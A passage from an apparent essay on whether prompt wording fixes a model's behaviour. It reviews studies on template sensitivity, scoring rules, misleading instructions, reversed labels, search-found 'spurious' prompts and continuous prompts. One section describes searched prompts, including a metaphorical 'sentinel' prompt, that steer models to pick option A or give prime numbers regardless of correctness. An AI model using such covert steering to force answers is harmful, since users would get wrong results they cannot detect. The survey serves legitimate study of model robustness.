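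F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × ½ × ½ / (½ + ½) = ½

So a completely correct reply gets half marks.

Another rule compares the probabilities of the options as the next token and records the most probable one as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would write. In the first example, the model is about to write "I", so that token might have a probability of 97%, while "A" has 0.2% and "B" has 0.1%. The rule records A, although the model would have gone on to choose B.

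The third method uses a second language model as a judge. The judge is given the question, the stored answer and the reply, and is asked whether the two answers match. A competent judge would accept both "I have chosen option B" and "Fifty years".

### The same models with a judge

Hua and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, using twelve paraphrased templates for each benchmark. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional rule compared the probabilities of the options. The alternative was to have Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the answers.

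On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under the conventional rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so under the worst template the rule may have been picking up little more than noise. With the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points around a mean of 90%. (The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores. That must be a slip, because twelve scores with this standard deviation can lie at most about 2.5 points apart.)

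They also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means two templates give the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Finally, three students graded one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional rule | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates (students) |
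|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover only the four open models. With so few models the measure is coarse, and swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8, but the rise on ARC-Challenge is still too large to dismiss. The MATH row shows that the scoring problem can be fixed without a judge. The conventional rule for MATH simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, so it accepts a correct answer in most of the forms a model might use.

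On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the open models still depended heavily on the template when the judge scored the answers. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 there when they include the three commercial models, but adding models of clearly different ability makes any ranking more stable.

A judge is also a language model, so it can add variation of its own. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge scores was 2 points when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better, using two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets for eight questions out of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Checking a reply against a stored answer is easier and leaves less room for doubt. On that task,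 Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the students on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least with one another.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

The students' marks are the best evidence in the study, and they don't fully support its conclusion that templates have little effect on correctness. Overall, Gemma-2 was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve for 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%, so it was right under some templates and wrong under others for 24 of the 50 questions. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain these changes.

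Averages stay stable in spite of this because a template that loses some questions gains others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures how much of the variation is of this kind. For each question, take the gap between the model's best and worst scores over the templates, and average these gaps to get the local span. Then average each template's scores over all questions, and call the gap between the best and worst template the global span. The share of the variation that a ranking of templates misses is

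1 − global span / local span

A benchmark's average score hides much of how changing the template affects individual questions. The hidden share averaged 54% across eleven benchmarks and four small models, and it exceeded 70% on four of the benchmarks. It would be zero if one template were best for every question and another were worst for every question.

Individual answers matter more than average accuracy for deciding whether prompts have a fixed meaning. Someone who asks a model one question gets one answer. If a change of template makes that answer wrong, it doesn't help them that the model now gets a different question right.

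### Replies that a program cannot read

*Format Sensitivity Index* directly measures how often the marking program fails. It collected 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks. The prompts used five "wrappers" that ask for the answer in different forms, such as plain text, labelled fields or JSON (a machine-readable data format). If the program could not extract an answer from an output, that output counted as wrong.

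| Model | Average gap in accuracy between best and worst wrapper | Average gap in readable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22 points | 28 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

When the wrapper asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with markdown code-block markers. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the outputs and put Phi-4's accuracy at 0.7%. This score doesn't show that Phi-4 had become unable to answer the questions. Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, the share of readable outputs accounted for 82% of the variation in accuracy that remained after adjusting for average differences between models, tasks and wrappers.

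That figure partly follows from the definitions. Accuracy cannot exceed the share of readable outputs, so when that share falls close to zero, accuracy must too. The experiment also cut off every output at 24 tokens, which left little room for the reasoning that one wrapper asked the model to do before answering.

The rule was also right about Phi-4 in one sense. The wrapper included the instruction "No markdown", and Phi-4 used markdown. It failed to carry out part of the request, which would break a program that relied on the output. But this failure concerns the form of the reply and isn't evidence about whether the model understood the question differently. The wrappers also aren't format variants in the sense of premise 2, because asking for JSON and asking for plain text are different requests.

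### Measuring without any scoring rule

One can avoid the problem by comparing probabilities instead of marks. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take a set of prompts with the same intent, p₁ to pₙ, and the model's reply to each, d₁ to dₙ. They then calculate how much the probability of each reply changes when another prompt in the set takes the place of the one that produced it:

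sensitivity = average over pairs i ≠ j of |log P(dⱼ | pᵢ) − log P(dⱼ | pⱼ)| / (number of tokens in dⱼ)

This measure needs no stored answer, and it is close to a measure of functional meaning because the KL divergence is built from the same kind of difference. In eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, changing the template on multiple-choice questions gave values between 0.8 and 1.7. If the logarithms are natural, the probability of a reply typically changed by a factor of two to five per token. Spelling errors gave values below 0.2 in seven of the eight models. Instruction tuning did not reliably reduce sensitivity. It lowered the value for template changes from 1.12 to 0.81 in Llama-2-7B but raised it from 1.22 to 1.46 in Mistral-7B.

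So functional meaning does change with the template, whatever the scoring rule. But this measure errs in the opposite direction from a judge, because it counts differences in wording even when the answer is the same. If one template leads to "B" and another to "The answer is B", the probabilities differ greatly. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent replies in different words can raise the value. They also found that adding even one solved example to the prompt almost always lowered it considerably, probably because the example shows the model what form the reply should take.

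### Whether the two sides studied the same thing

A defender of the original evidence can reply that Hua and colleagues ran a different kind of test. They paraphrased instructions for models trained to follow them, whereas Sclar and colleagues varied separators and capitals in prompts with solved examples, and often used base models.

The two sets of variants overlap. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates differ in wording, in whether the options have letters or numbers, and in the brackets and colons around them. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference in results either. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned relative of a model that Sclar and colleagues used, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points under the conventional scoring rule to 1.8 with a judge.

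The reply is stronger for base models, since Hua and colleagues tested none. Their multiple-choice templates also contain no solved examples. When a prompt shows several solved items and ends with an empty answer field, the label is the natural next token. The model is then much less likely to begin with words like "I have chosen", so comparing the probabilities of the options is a fairer test. Hua and colleagues' criticism therefore does little to explain the median spread of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found with that rule. It applies more to the larger spreads they found for generated text, where a reply had to begin with the right answer.

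Scoring a model by comparing the probabilities of the answer options can even conceal sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* found smaller gaps between the best and worst templates with this rule than when it scored the generated text. Under this rule, an answer counts as correct if the right option is even slightly more probable than the others, however much the rest of the distribution changes. Whether the rule exaggerates or conceals sensitivity depends on whether the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with one of the options.

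### Newer models

The template hardly affects recent models on short questions that they can answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to eight models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering. One prompt just asked the question, one told the model to act as an expert and follow a method, and one asked for only a letter. Across these prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

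Scores so close to 100% have little room to change. But the scores of two small models in the same study, around 57% and 63%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points. One of these models had scored 53% with one prompt and 70% with another on a separate test of only 77 questions, but Ku could not reproduce that difference on the larger set. These are average scores, so individual answers may still have changed.

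Differences between formats appear when the task approaches the limit of what a model can do. *Prompt Design at Scale* presented the same invented facts as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and asked models to recall them. With up to about 64,000 tokens of facts, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three smaller models scored 98% or more in every format. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 38% with plain text but stayed between 82% and 87% with the other formats. At about 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 87% with plain text and 67% with markdown or prose.

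Each of these scores rests on 20 questions asked three times, so a gap of 20 points is about four questions. Refusals also account for part of the gap. *Prompt Design at Scale* reports that three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers with markdown at that length were statements that it had insufficient information. Still, when the model refuses in one format and answers correctly in another, the difference comes from the prompt's effect on the model rather than from the scoring rule.

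The location of an instruction can also matter. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort 48 short messages into four categories with meaningless names, and varied where the category definitions appeared. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored 91% when the definitions were in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 80% in the description of the output field, and 68% in the user's message. The software forced every output into a set format, so unreadable replies can't explain the gap. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 scored 100% in all three cases, and GPT-5.5 did so with or without reasoning.

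The form of the reply can also affect the answer itself. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) had models solve hard mathematics problems either in free text or in JSON with fields for each stage of the solution. A program could extract an answer from every completed response.

| Model | Free text | Same detailed request in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
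| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from responses that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan quadrupled its token limit. The weaker models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they could reason freely first and then convert the result to JSON, which suggests that producing JSON interfered with solving the problem. Asking for JSON changes the request, as the wrappers did, so this result doesn't show the same request having two effects. It does show that a drop in accuracy under a strict output format need not come from the scoring.

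The best format differs between newer models too. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculations about electricity networks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its smallest average error with the same prompt format that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 its largest. This favours the weights hypothesis over the training-text hypothesis, though it is one comparison on 50 cases.

### Training a model to ignore the format

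If sensitivity to format is a fault in the model, developers should be able to train it away. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* fine-tuned four base models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on eleven datasets with unseen tasks and templates. Training adjusts each weight up or down in response to each example. When the same example appeared in several templates, 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2-1B received opposite adjustments from at least two templates. Ordinary training averages these adjustments, so they partly cancel.

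The thesis tries two methods of resolving the conflict. For each weight, both discard some of the pushes and average only those in the direction with the greater total force. On the two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the methods nearly halved how much a single question's score varied across templates. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, where training adjusted only a small set of added weights, they gave no such advantage. Scores on those models varied less than half as much to begin with, so size made more difference than the method. Lower variation doesn't always mean better answers. In one of the examples examined by hand in the thesis, the trained model gives the same wrong answer under every template.

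In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of format. They rewrote each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions as a true-or-false question, a sentence with a gap and an open question. Of the questions GLM4-9B answered correctly in at least one form, it answered 15.8% correctly in all four. Training on all the forms raised this share to 21.3%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone improved multiple-choice scores but lowered the share slightly, to 14.8%. The larger GLM4-32B reached 28.9% without extra training and 33.3% with it.

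The low percentages exaggerate the problem because the four forms are not equally hard. A model can guess a true-or-false answer but has to recall the answer to an open question. The comparison does show that practice with varied forms, and not just more practice, made the models more consistent.

### What remains of premise 2

Premise 2 is still true if "effect" means the distribution over outputs, since almost any edit changes that distribution, but this makes the premise too easy to satisfy to support much of an argument. If "effect" means average accuracy, the premise holds for some older base models and for models working near their limits, but often fails for instruction-tuned models on ordinary questions once answers are scored correctly. The evidence best supports the premise for single answers, where changing the template but not the request can determine whether a model gets a question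 right, mostly on questions where it is unsure.

That is enough to show that a prompt's conventional meaning does not completely determine its effect. The language hypothesis would also predict such sensitivity in an imperfect reader, but it would not predict that different formats work well for different models.

The training results are consistent with prompts having a fixed meaning, if the earlier sensitivity was misinterpretation that training reduced. They are also consistent with the weights supplying the meaning, since the prompts stayed the same and only the weights changed. A developer could presumably also train a model to treat a colon as an instruction to answer in French, and the rules of English wouldn't prevent it, so the weights ultimately determine what a prompt causes.

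But the weights hypothesis also includes the claim that conventional meaning is a poor guide to a prompt's effect, and the training results count against that claim. People read the templates to decide which ones made the same request. Small models trained on those templates then became more consistent on new tasks and templates. They had learned something general about which differences in a prompt leave the request unchanged, as judged by its conventional meaning.

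## Readable prompts whose text does not say what they do

Changing a prompt's format leaves its request intact, so format sensitivity can show only that a prompt's conventional meaning does not fully determine its effect. Prompts with a clear meaning that does not match what the model does are harder to reconcile with the language hypothesis. Researchers have produced such mismatches using irrelevant instructions, wrongly labelled examples, automatic search and directly trained vectors.

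### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether an instruction has to describe the task. They wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some were proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second sentence. Misleading templates asked a different question, such as whether the first sentence was sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the sentences, such as a tip about boiling bonito flakes, and "null" templates contained only the two sentences.

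In most of the comparisons, the models also had between 4 and 256 solved examples. With these examples, irrelevant templates worked about as well as proper instructions in every model, from ALBERT with 235 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But for every model except GPT-3, the researchers used the examples to adjust the weights, and a model can learn the task from such training whatever the template's wording. GPT-3 had 16 examples in its prompt, which also demonstrate the task.

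The results without any examples are better evidence. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and when the question between the sentences was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences in the test were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have output "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. With a remark about Middle English inflections in place of a question, T0++ scored 72%. However, it was the only model that did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind of template.

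The usual meanings of the words used as answers had a large effect on performance, even where the meaning of the whole instruction had little. When ALBERT had to answer "no" if the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" if it did not, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower than when the words had their usual meanings. T0, a smaller relative of T0++, often learned much faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

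Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using nearly 600 responses from paid participants. For the misleading instructions, they chose sentences on which the two possible tasks have opposite answers. In one item, participants read that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and are asked whether there are "lots of similar words" in the sentence "A Female rabbit is called a buck". They will answer yes if they compare the words, but no if they check whether the sentence follows from what they read.

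People ignored irrelevant remarks much as the models did. With the Middle English remark, 79% of people's answers were correct as judgments of whether one sentence followed from another, compared with 67% to 83% for four models. But people usually followed misleading instructions, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep judging whether one sentence followed from the other. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to people, but not consistently. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it answered as if asked whether one followed from the other on all five test items.

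An irrelevant prompt that works is weak evidence against the language hypothesis, because people also infer the task from just two sentences and a choice between yes and no. The misleading prompts are stronger evidence, because a competent reader follows them and the older models did not. GPT-4 partly improved, as we would expect if the failures were misreadings.

### Examples with the wrong labels

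Worked examples can also conflict with the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 worked examples in each prompt and replaced their labels with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of computing the answer, on 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

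Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual method, which predicts the label from the text. Showing only the texts or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that a model uses examples mostly to identify what kind of text and answer to expect, and that the link between a positive review and the word "positive" comes from training. That fits the training-text hypothesis well, since even a badly labelled list of reviews is good evidence of what sort of document the prompt is.

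The averages make labels look less important than they are. Three of the models were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets under the usual method, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, and nearly 14 points on one financial news dataset when the labels were only random. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply, reanalysed the experiments and found that correct labels did affect performance in some settings.

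Random labels are also a mild test, because in a task with two labels about half of them are still right. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed all the labels, so every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. They still scored the models against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer more than three quarters of the time. Small models' scores hardly changed. The largest models could also learn labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", with only a small loss of accuracy.

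Instruction tuning made models rely more on the ordinary meanings of the labels. With reversed labels in the prompt, the accuracy of Google's PaLM on the original labels fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that extra training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the lost ability to follow reversed labels, even though none of the training examples had reversed labels.

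Small models still struggled to follow reversed labels in 2025. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their predictions matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about what guessing between two labels would produce. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate is zero by definition because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

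A person who reads 32 reviews with all the labels reversed will conclude that the writer has swapped the meanings of "positive" and "negative", and will label new reviews the same way. The large models' behaviour should therefore not be counted as a failure to respect conventional meaning. This is Davidson's point about passing theories, applied to a prompt. Random labels suggest no alternative use, so it is reasonable to fall back on the ordinary one.

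### A search for irrelevant prompts that help

The studies discussed so far used prompts that people wrote. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable prompts that improve a model's answers but are unrelated to the task. The search uses only the model's outputs and doesn't change its weights.

A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidate system prompts, with instructions to avoid the subject of the test and any advice on how to do well. A filter then rejects candidates that contain forbidden words. For mathematics these include "equation", "proof", "number" and "calculate"; medical prompts may not mention diagnosis or patients, and prompts for murder mysteries may not mention clues or deduction. The target model answers a batch of training questions with each remaining prompt. The five prompts that give the highest accuracy are used as examples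 for writing 24 new ones. After three such rounds, the final prompt is chosen using a separate set of questions.

The winning prompts are odd. The one for Qwen3.5-27B on school arithmetic describes the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until one symbol is left. On harder mathematics, the best prompt for Qwen3.5-0.8B describes the model as a lighthouse keeper beside a sea of liquid mercury.

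Batorski and colleagues compared these prompts with seven standard ones that suit any task, such as a request to reason step by step, and with PromptWizard, a program that tailors a prompt to a particular test. They also searched for one spurious prompt per model to use on all the tests. Accuracy averaged over seven tests was as follows.

| Target model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious, one per test | Spurious, one for all tests |
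|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

On the two small models, the best standard prompt did slightly better than the spurious ones. On the two larger models, the spurious prompts beat the best standard prompt by 8 and 13 points, but they beat PromptWizard only on Qwen3.5-27B. Part of their advantage must come from the search, which used labelled questions to pick the best of nearly a hundred candidates, while the standard prompts had no such tuning.

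### Better reasoning or shorter answers

A limit on reply length may explain much of the rest. Batorski and colleagues cut off every reply at 256 tokens, fewer than 200 words. Several of the standard prompts ask for long answers, with a plan, similar problems or a series of smaller questions. A model that follows these prompts may run out of tokens before it reaches its answer, leaving no answer for the scoring program to mark as correct. The spurious prompts typically forbid explanation and ask for a last line that begins "Final answer:".

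The pattern of gains fits this explanation. On OpenBookQA, a set of short science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 96% with both its spurious prompt and the best standard ones. The gains were large on tests that need longer solutions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score rose from 49% with the best standard prompt to 67%, and on competition mathematics it rose from 34% to 46%.

The single prompt used with Qwen3.5-27B on all seven tests supports the same conclusion. It tells the model to apply an "output filter" that removes context and justification and leaves only the result. This is a plain request for a short answer, and it worked as well on average as the seven specialised prompts. None of the standard prompts asks for brevity, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an irrelevant story from the effect of an instruction to be brief.

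Many of the stories are also relevant to their tasks. One prompt for graduate-level science questions describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot. Anyone who saw it above a four-option question would understand that they should choose the option that fits. One prompt for murder mysteries even contains the words "Identify the correct vector".

Batorski and colleagues argue that the prompts are unrelated to the tasks, because their measured similarity to the task descriptions was about the same as for random texts. Such a measure mostly picks up shared subject matter and could easily miss a metaphorical instruction to pick one option and stop.

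The prompts for competition mathematics are a better example of a mismatch, because they ask the model to describe scenery or baking. Qwen3.5-0.8B answered 24.7% of the questions correctly when prompted to act as a lighthouse keeper and 20% with the best standard prompt. All the standard scores on this test are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions, so the difference is about five questions. The model presumably solved the problem without following the instruction to describe scenery, much as people ignored the remark about Middle English.

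### Steering towards a chosen answer

Batorski and colleagues also searched for spurious prompts that make a model choose option A whether or not it is right. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on at least 99% of questions in all three multiple-choice tests, compared with 89% to 92% when the prompt was "Always pick the first answer". The difference was larger for OLMo-3-7B on OpenBookQA, where the model chose A 74% of the time with the spurious prompt and 24% with the direct command.

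The printed example casts the model as a sentinel in a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. When options appear, the prompt continues, "the first one is the only presence felt". This is a metaphorical instruction to choose the first option. The generator was instructed to write such a metaphor, and the suggested phrasings included "the initial path is the only path". Surprisingly, the metaphor worked better than the direct command, which counts against a simple version of the language hypothesis.

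*Spurious Prompts* tried to make models answer arithmetic questions with an even number, a prime number or a number below 10, whatever the right answer. It states that direct instructions were usually weaker than spurious prompts, but its figures show this only for the two small models. With the larger models, direct instructions worked better.

| Target model | Prime: direct | Prime: spurious | Below 10: direct | Below 10: spurious |
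|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 13% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14% | 15% | 23% | 31% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17% | 15% | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 15% | 78% | 18% |

The spurious prompts produced prime numbers 14% to 15% of the time in all four models. Because the rate was so uniform, it may just be how often the models give primes without any steering. The direct instruction to give a prime number had little effect on the small models but a large effect on Qwen3.5-27B. This more capable model responded far more to the plain request than to a hint about something "indivisible".

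### Transfer to other models and tests

Batorski and colleagues tested whether the prompts depended on the model by trying those they had found for OLMo-3-7B on the two small models. They conclude that the prompts transfer poorly and that their effects are specific to one model and one test, but the figures support only the second conclusion.

When the test stayed the same, five of the six transferred prompts scored 1 to 5 points below the prompt found for that model. The sixth, used with Qwen3.5-0.8B on school arithmetic, scored 15 points below. The small losses are not strong evidence that prompts transfer, because accuracy on the medical test, for example, hardly depended on the prompt in the small models.

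The collapses in accuracy came when a prompt for one test was used on another. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on arithmetic with its arithmetic prompt, 85% with its prompt for competition mathematics, and 14% with its prompt for medical questions. With the medical prompt, the two small models scored 2% and 0.1%. Even poor reasoning would seldom produce scores so close to zero.

The answer format is a more likely cause. The medical questions are multiple choice, and the spurious prompts that Batorski and colleagues print for other multiple-choice tests ask for the letter of an option. If the medical prompts do too, a model that follows them on an arithmetic question will end with a letter when the scoring program requires a number. The collapse would then come from the request for a letter, which is the part of the prompt with the clearest conventional meaning.

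### Prompts that are mostly gibberish

Batorski and colleagues then asked whether the stories had to make sense. They had the generator write prompts in which at least 65% of tokens were invented strings such as "zq!7aa", and ran the same search on GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

| Target model | Accuracy, readable | Accuracy, gibberish | Option A, readable | Option A, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
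| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.2% | 29.3% | 68% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.9% | 29.3% | 64% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.3% | 35.6% | 70% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.4% | 55.2% | 100% | 57% |

Gibberish gave higher accuracy than the standard prompts in two of the four models, by 2.2 and 0.7 points. The standard prompts' scores are all multiples of one ninetieth, so the test set seems to have 90 questions. A difference of 2.2 points would then be two questions, while the standard error of a single score is about 5 points, so this test is too small to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. For the three smaller models, the scores with either kind are barely distinguishable from the 25% that guessing would give.

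The gibberish prompts also keep some English. One includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and a request to finish with "only the option letter". These fragments specify the form of the answer, and the question supplies the rest of what a model needs. The generator's instructions ruled out prompts made entirely of gibberish because "the model will fail the task". Testing the English alone would show whether the gibberish contributes anything.

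To make a model choose option A, a prompt must convey something that the question does not, and gibberish did much worse at this in three of the four models. Batorski and colleagues conclude that steering a model to a specific answer requires coherent language. This fits the language hypothesis, according to which a garbled prompt can work only through its readable remnants. However, automatic search over single tokens, a different method, can find prompts that work without such remnants.

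### Continuous prompts that spell out an unrelated text

The mismatch between text and effect is most extreme in continuous prompts, which consist of trained vectors. Researchers have often interpreted these prompts by replacing each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest to it. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that they could make these words spell almost any text they chose while the prompt still performed its task.

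Ordinary training adjusts the vectors p to reduce the loss ℓ(p), a measure of how badly the model does the task with p in front of each question. The model's weights stay as they are. Khashabi and colleagues added a second term, which grows as the vectors move away from the embeddings e(t) of a chosen text t with L tokens:

ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ × ‖p − e(t)‖² / L

The constant γ sets the weight given to closeness to the text. At zero, the text has no influence, and at a very high value the vectors become the text's own embeddings and perform poorly on the task. A value of 0.01 gave a good compromise between closeness to the text and task performance.

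They trained such prompts for GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. The 62 target texts included instructions for other tasks, random sentences and a piece of code.

| Task | Accuracy without a target text | Accuracy with an unrelated target text | Overlap between nearest words and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
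| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

For example, one prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, in relative terms, whether or not the chosen text correctly described the task. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy than smaller ones. The method worked less well with texts of only four tokens, where less than 60% of the prompt's nearest words matched the chosen text.

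This happens because many vectors have the same nearest word, just as 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3. The model computes with the exact vector, so a small change to the vector can alter the output without changing the nearest word. The prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify the difference.

The words nearest to a continuous prompt are not the prompt itself. Someone who typed the instruction about two facts would give GPT-2 the embeddings of those words, not the trained vectors close to them. The experiment therefore shows that rounding vectors to words discards the information that matters, but it doesn't show that an English sentence can have an unrelated effect. Khashabi and colleagues also warn against interpreting continuous prompts by their nearest words.

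A few of their examples contain traces of the task. In the five-class film task, imperfect matches with the target text contained the stray word "terrible", which suits a bad review. It replaced "passive" in "passive sheep" and also appeared in the middle of the computer code. In the news task, where sport is one of the topics, one stray word was "Messi", the name of a footballer. Another stray word in the film task, "GoPro", has no obvious connection with reviews.

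### Translating the vectors into text

A better way of reading the vectors might recover the task. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained continuous prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a copy of the same model to take the vectors as input and write a description of the task, and tested it on 96 tasks it had not seen.

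Some translations were nearly right. For a task of filling a gap with one of two options, the translator produced an instruction to pick the correct answer and return "A" or "B". Others were far off, such as one that described a prompt for rating film reviews as a way to separate invitations from requests to retweet. A second translator, trained only on classification tasks, recovered on average 80% of the class names in new datasets.

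Kongsomjit and colleagues also used the translations as prompts. They scored the outputs from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answers. The continuous prompts averaged about 0.70 and the translations 0.22. A true description of the task did only slightly better than the translations, at about 0.24 on the training tasks. The continuous prompts were trained on hundreds of solved examples, so they probably encoded the expected wording of the answers as well as the task. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from replacing vectors with any short English description, rather than from errors in the translations.

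Selection also raised the 0.22 figure. The researchers generated ten translations of each prompt and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples; a single translation scored 0.18. Even so, 84% of the selected translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. They also worked on GPT-4o-mini with no loss in performance, so their effect was not specific to Llama.

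This supports the objection that the words nearest a vector are a poor interpretation of it. A continuous prompt can contain information about its task, and a trained translator can put at least some of that information into English. However, the translator learned what the vectors do only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Kongsomjit and colleagues expect that prompts trained on another model would need a new translator. English descriptions work across models because the models learned from text that follows the same conventions, but separately trained models have no comparable shared conventions for arbitrary vectors.

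Kongsomjit and colleagues tested their translator on ordinary continuous prompts, which had not been trained to resemble an unrelated text. A stricter test would be to give it a prompt that sorts news but whose nearest words are about two facts. If the translator described news topics, that would mean the task can still be read from the vectors despite the misleading words. If it described the two facts, that would mean the translator, too, relies on the nearest words.

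## How search finds unreadable prompts that work

Premise 4 of the argument against fixed meaning is that some strings with no conventional meaning have a reliable effect. The evidence for it comes from automatic searches over tokens. Continuous prompts can't support it because they are vectors that nobody can type. Searching over tokens is harder than training vectors. Training can move a vector slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a search program has to swap whole tokens and measure the result.

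### Changing one token at a time

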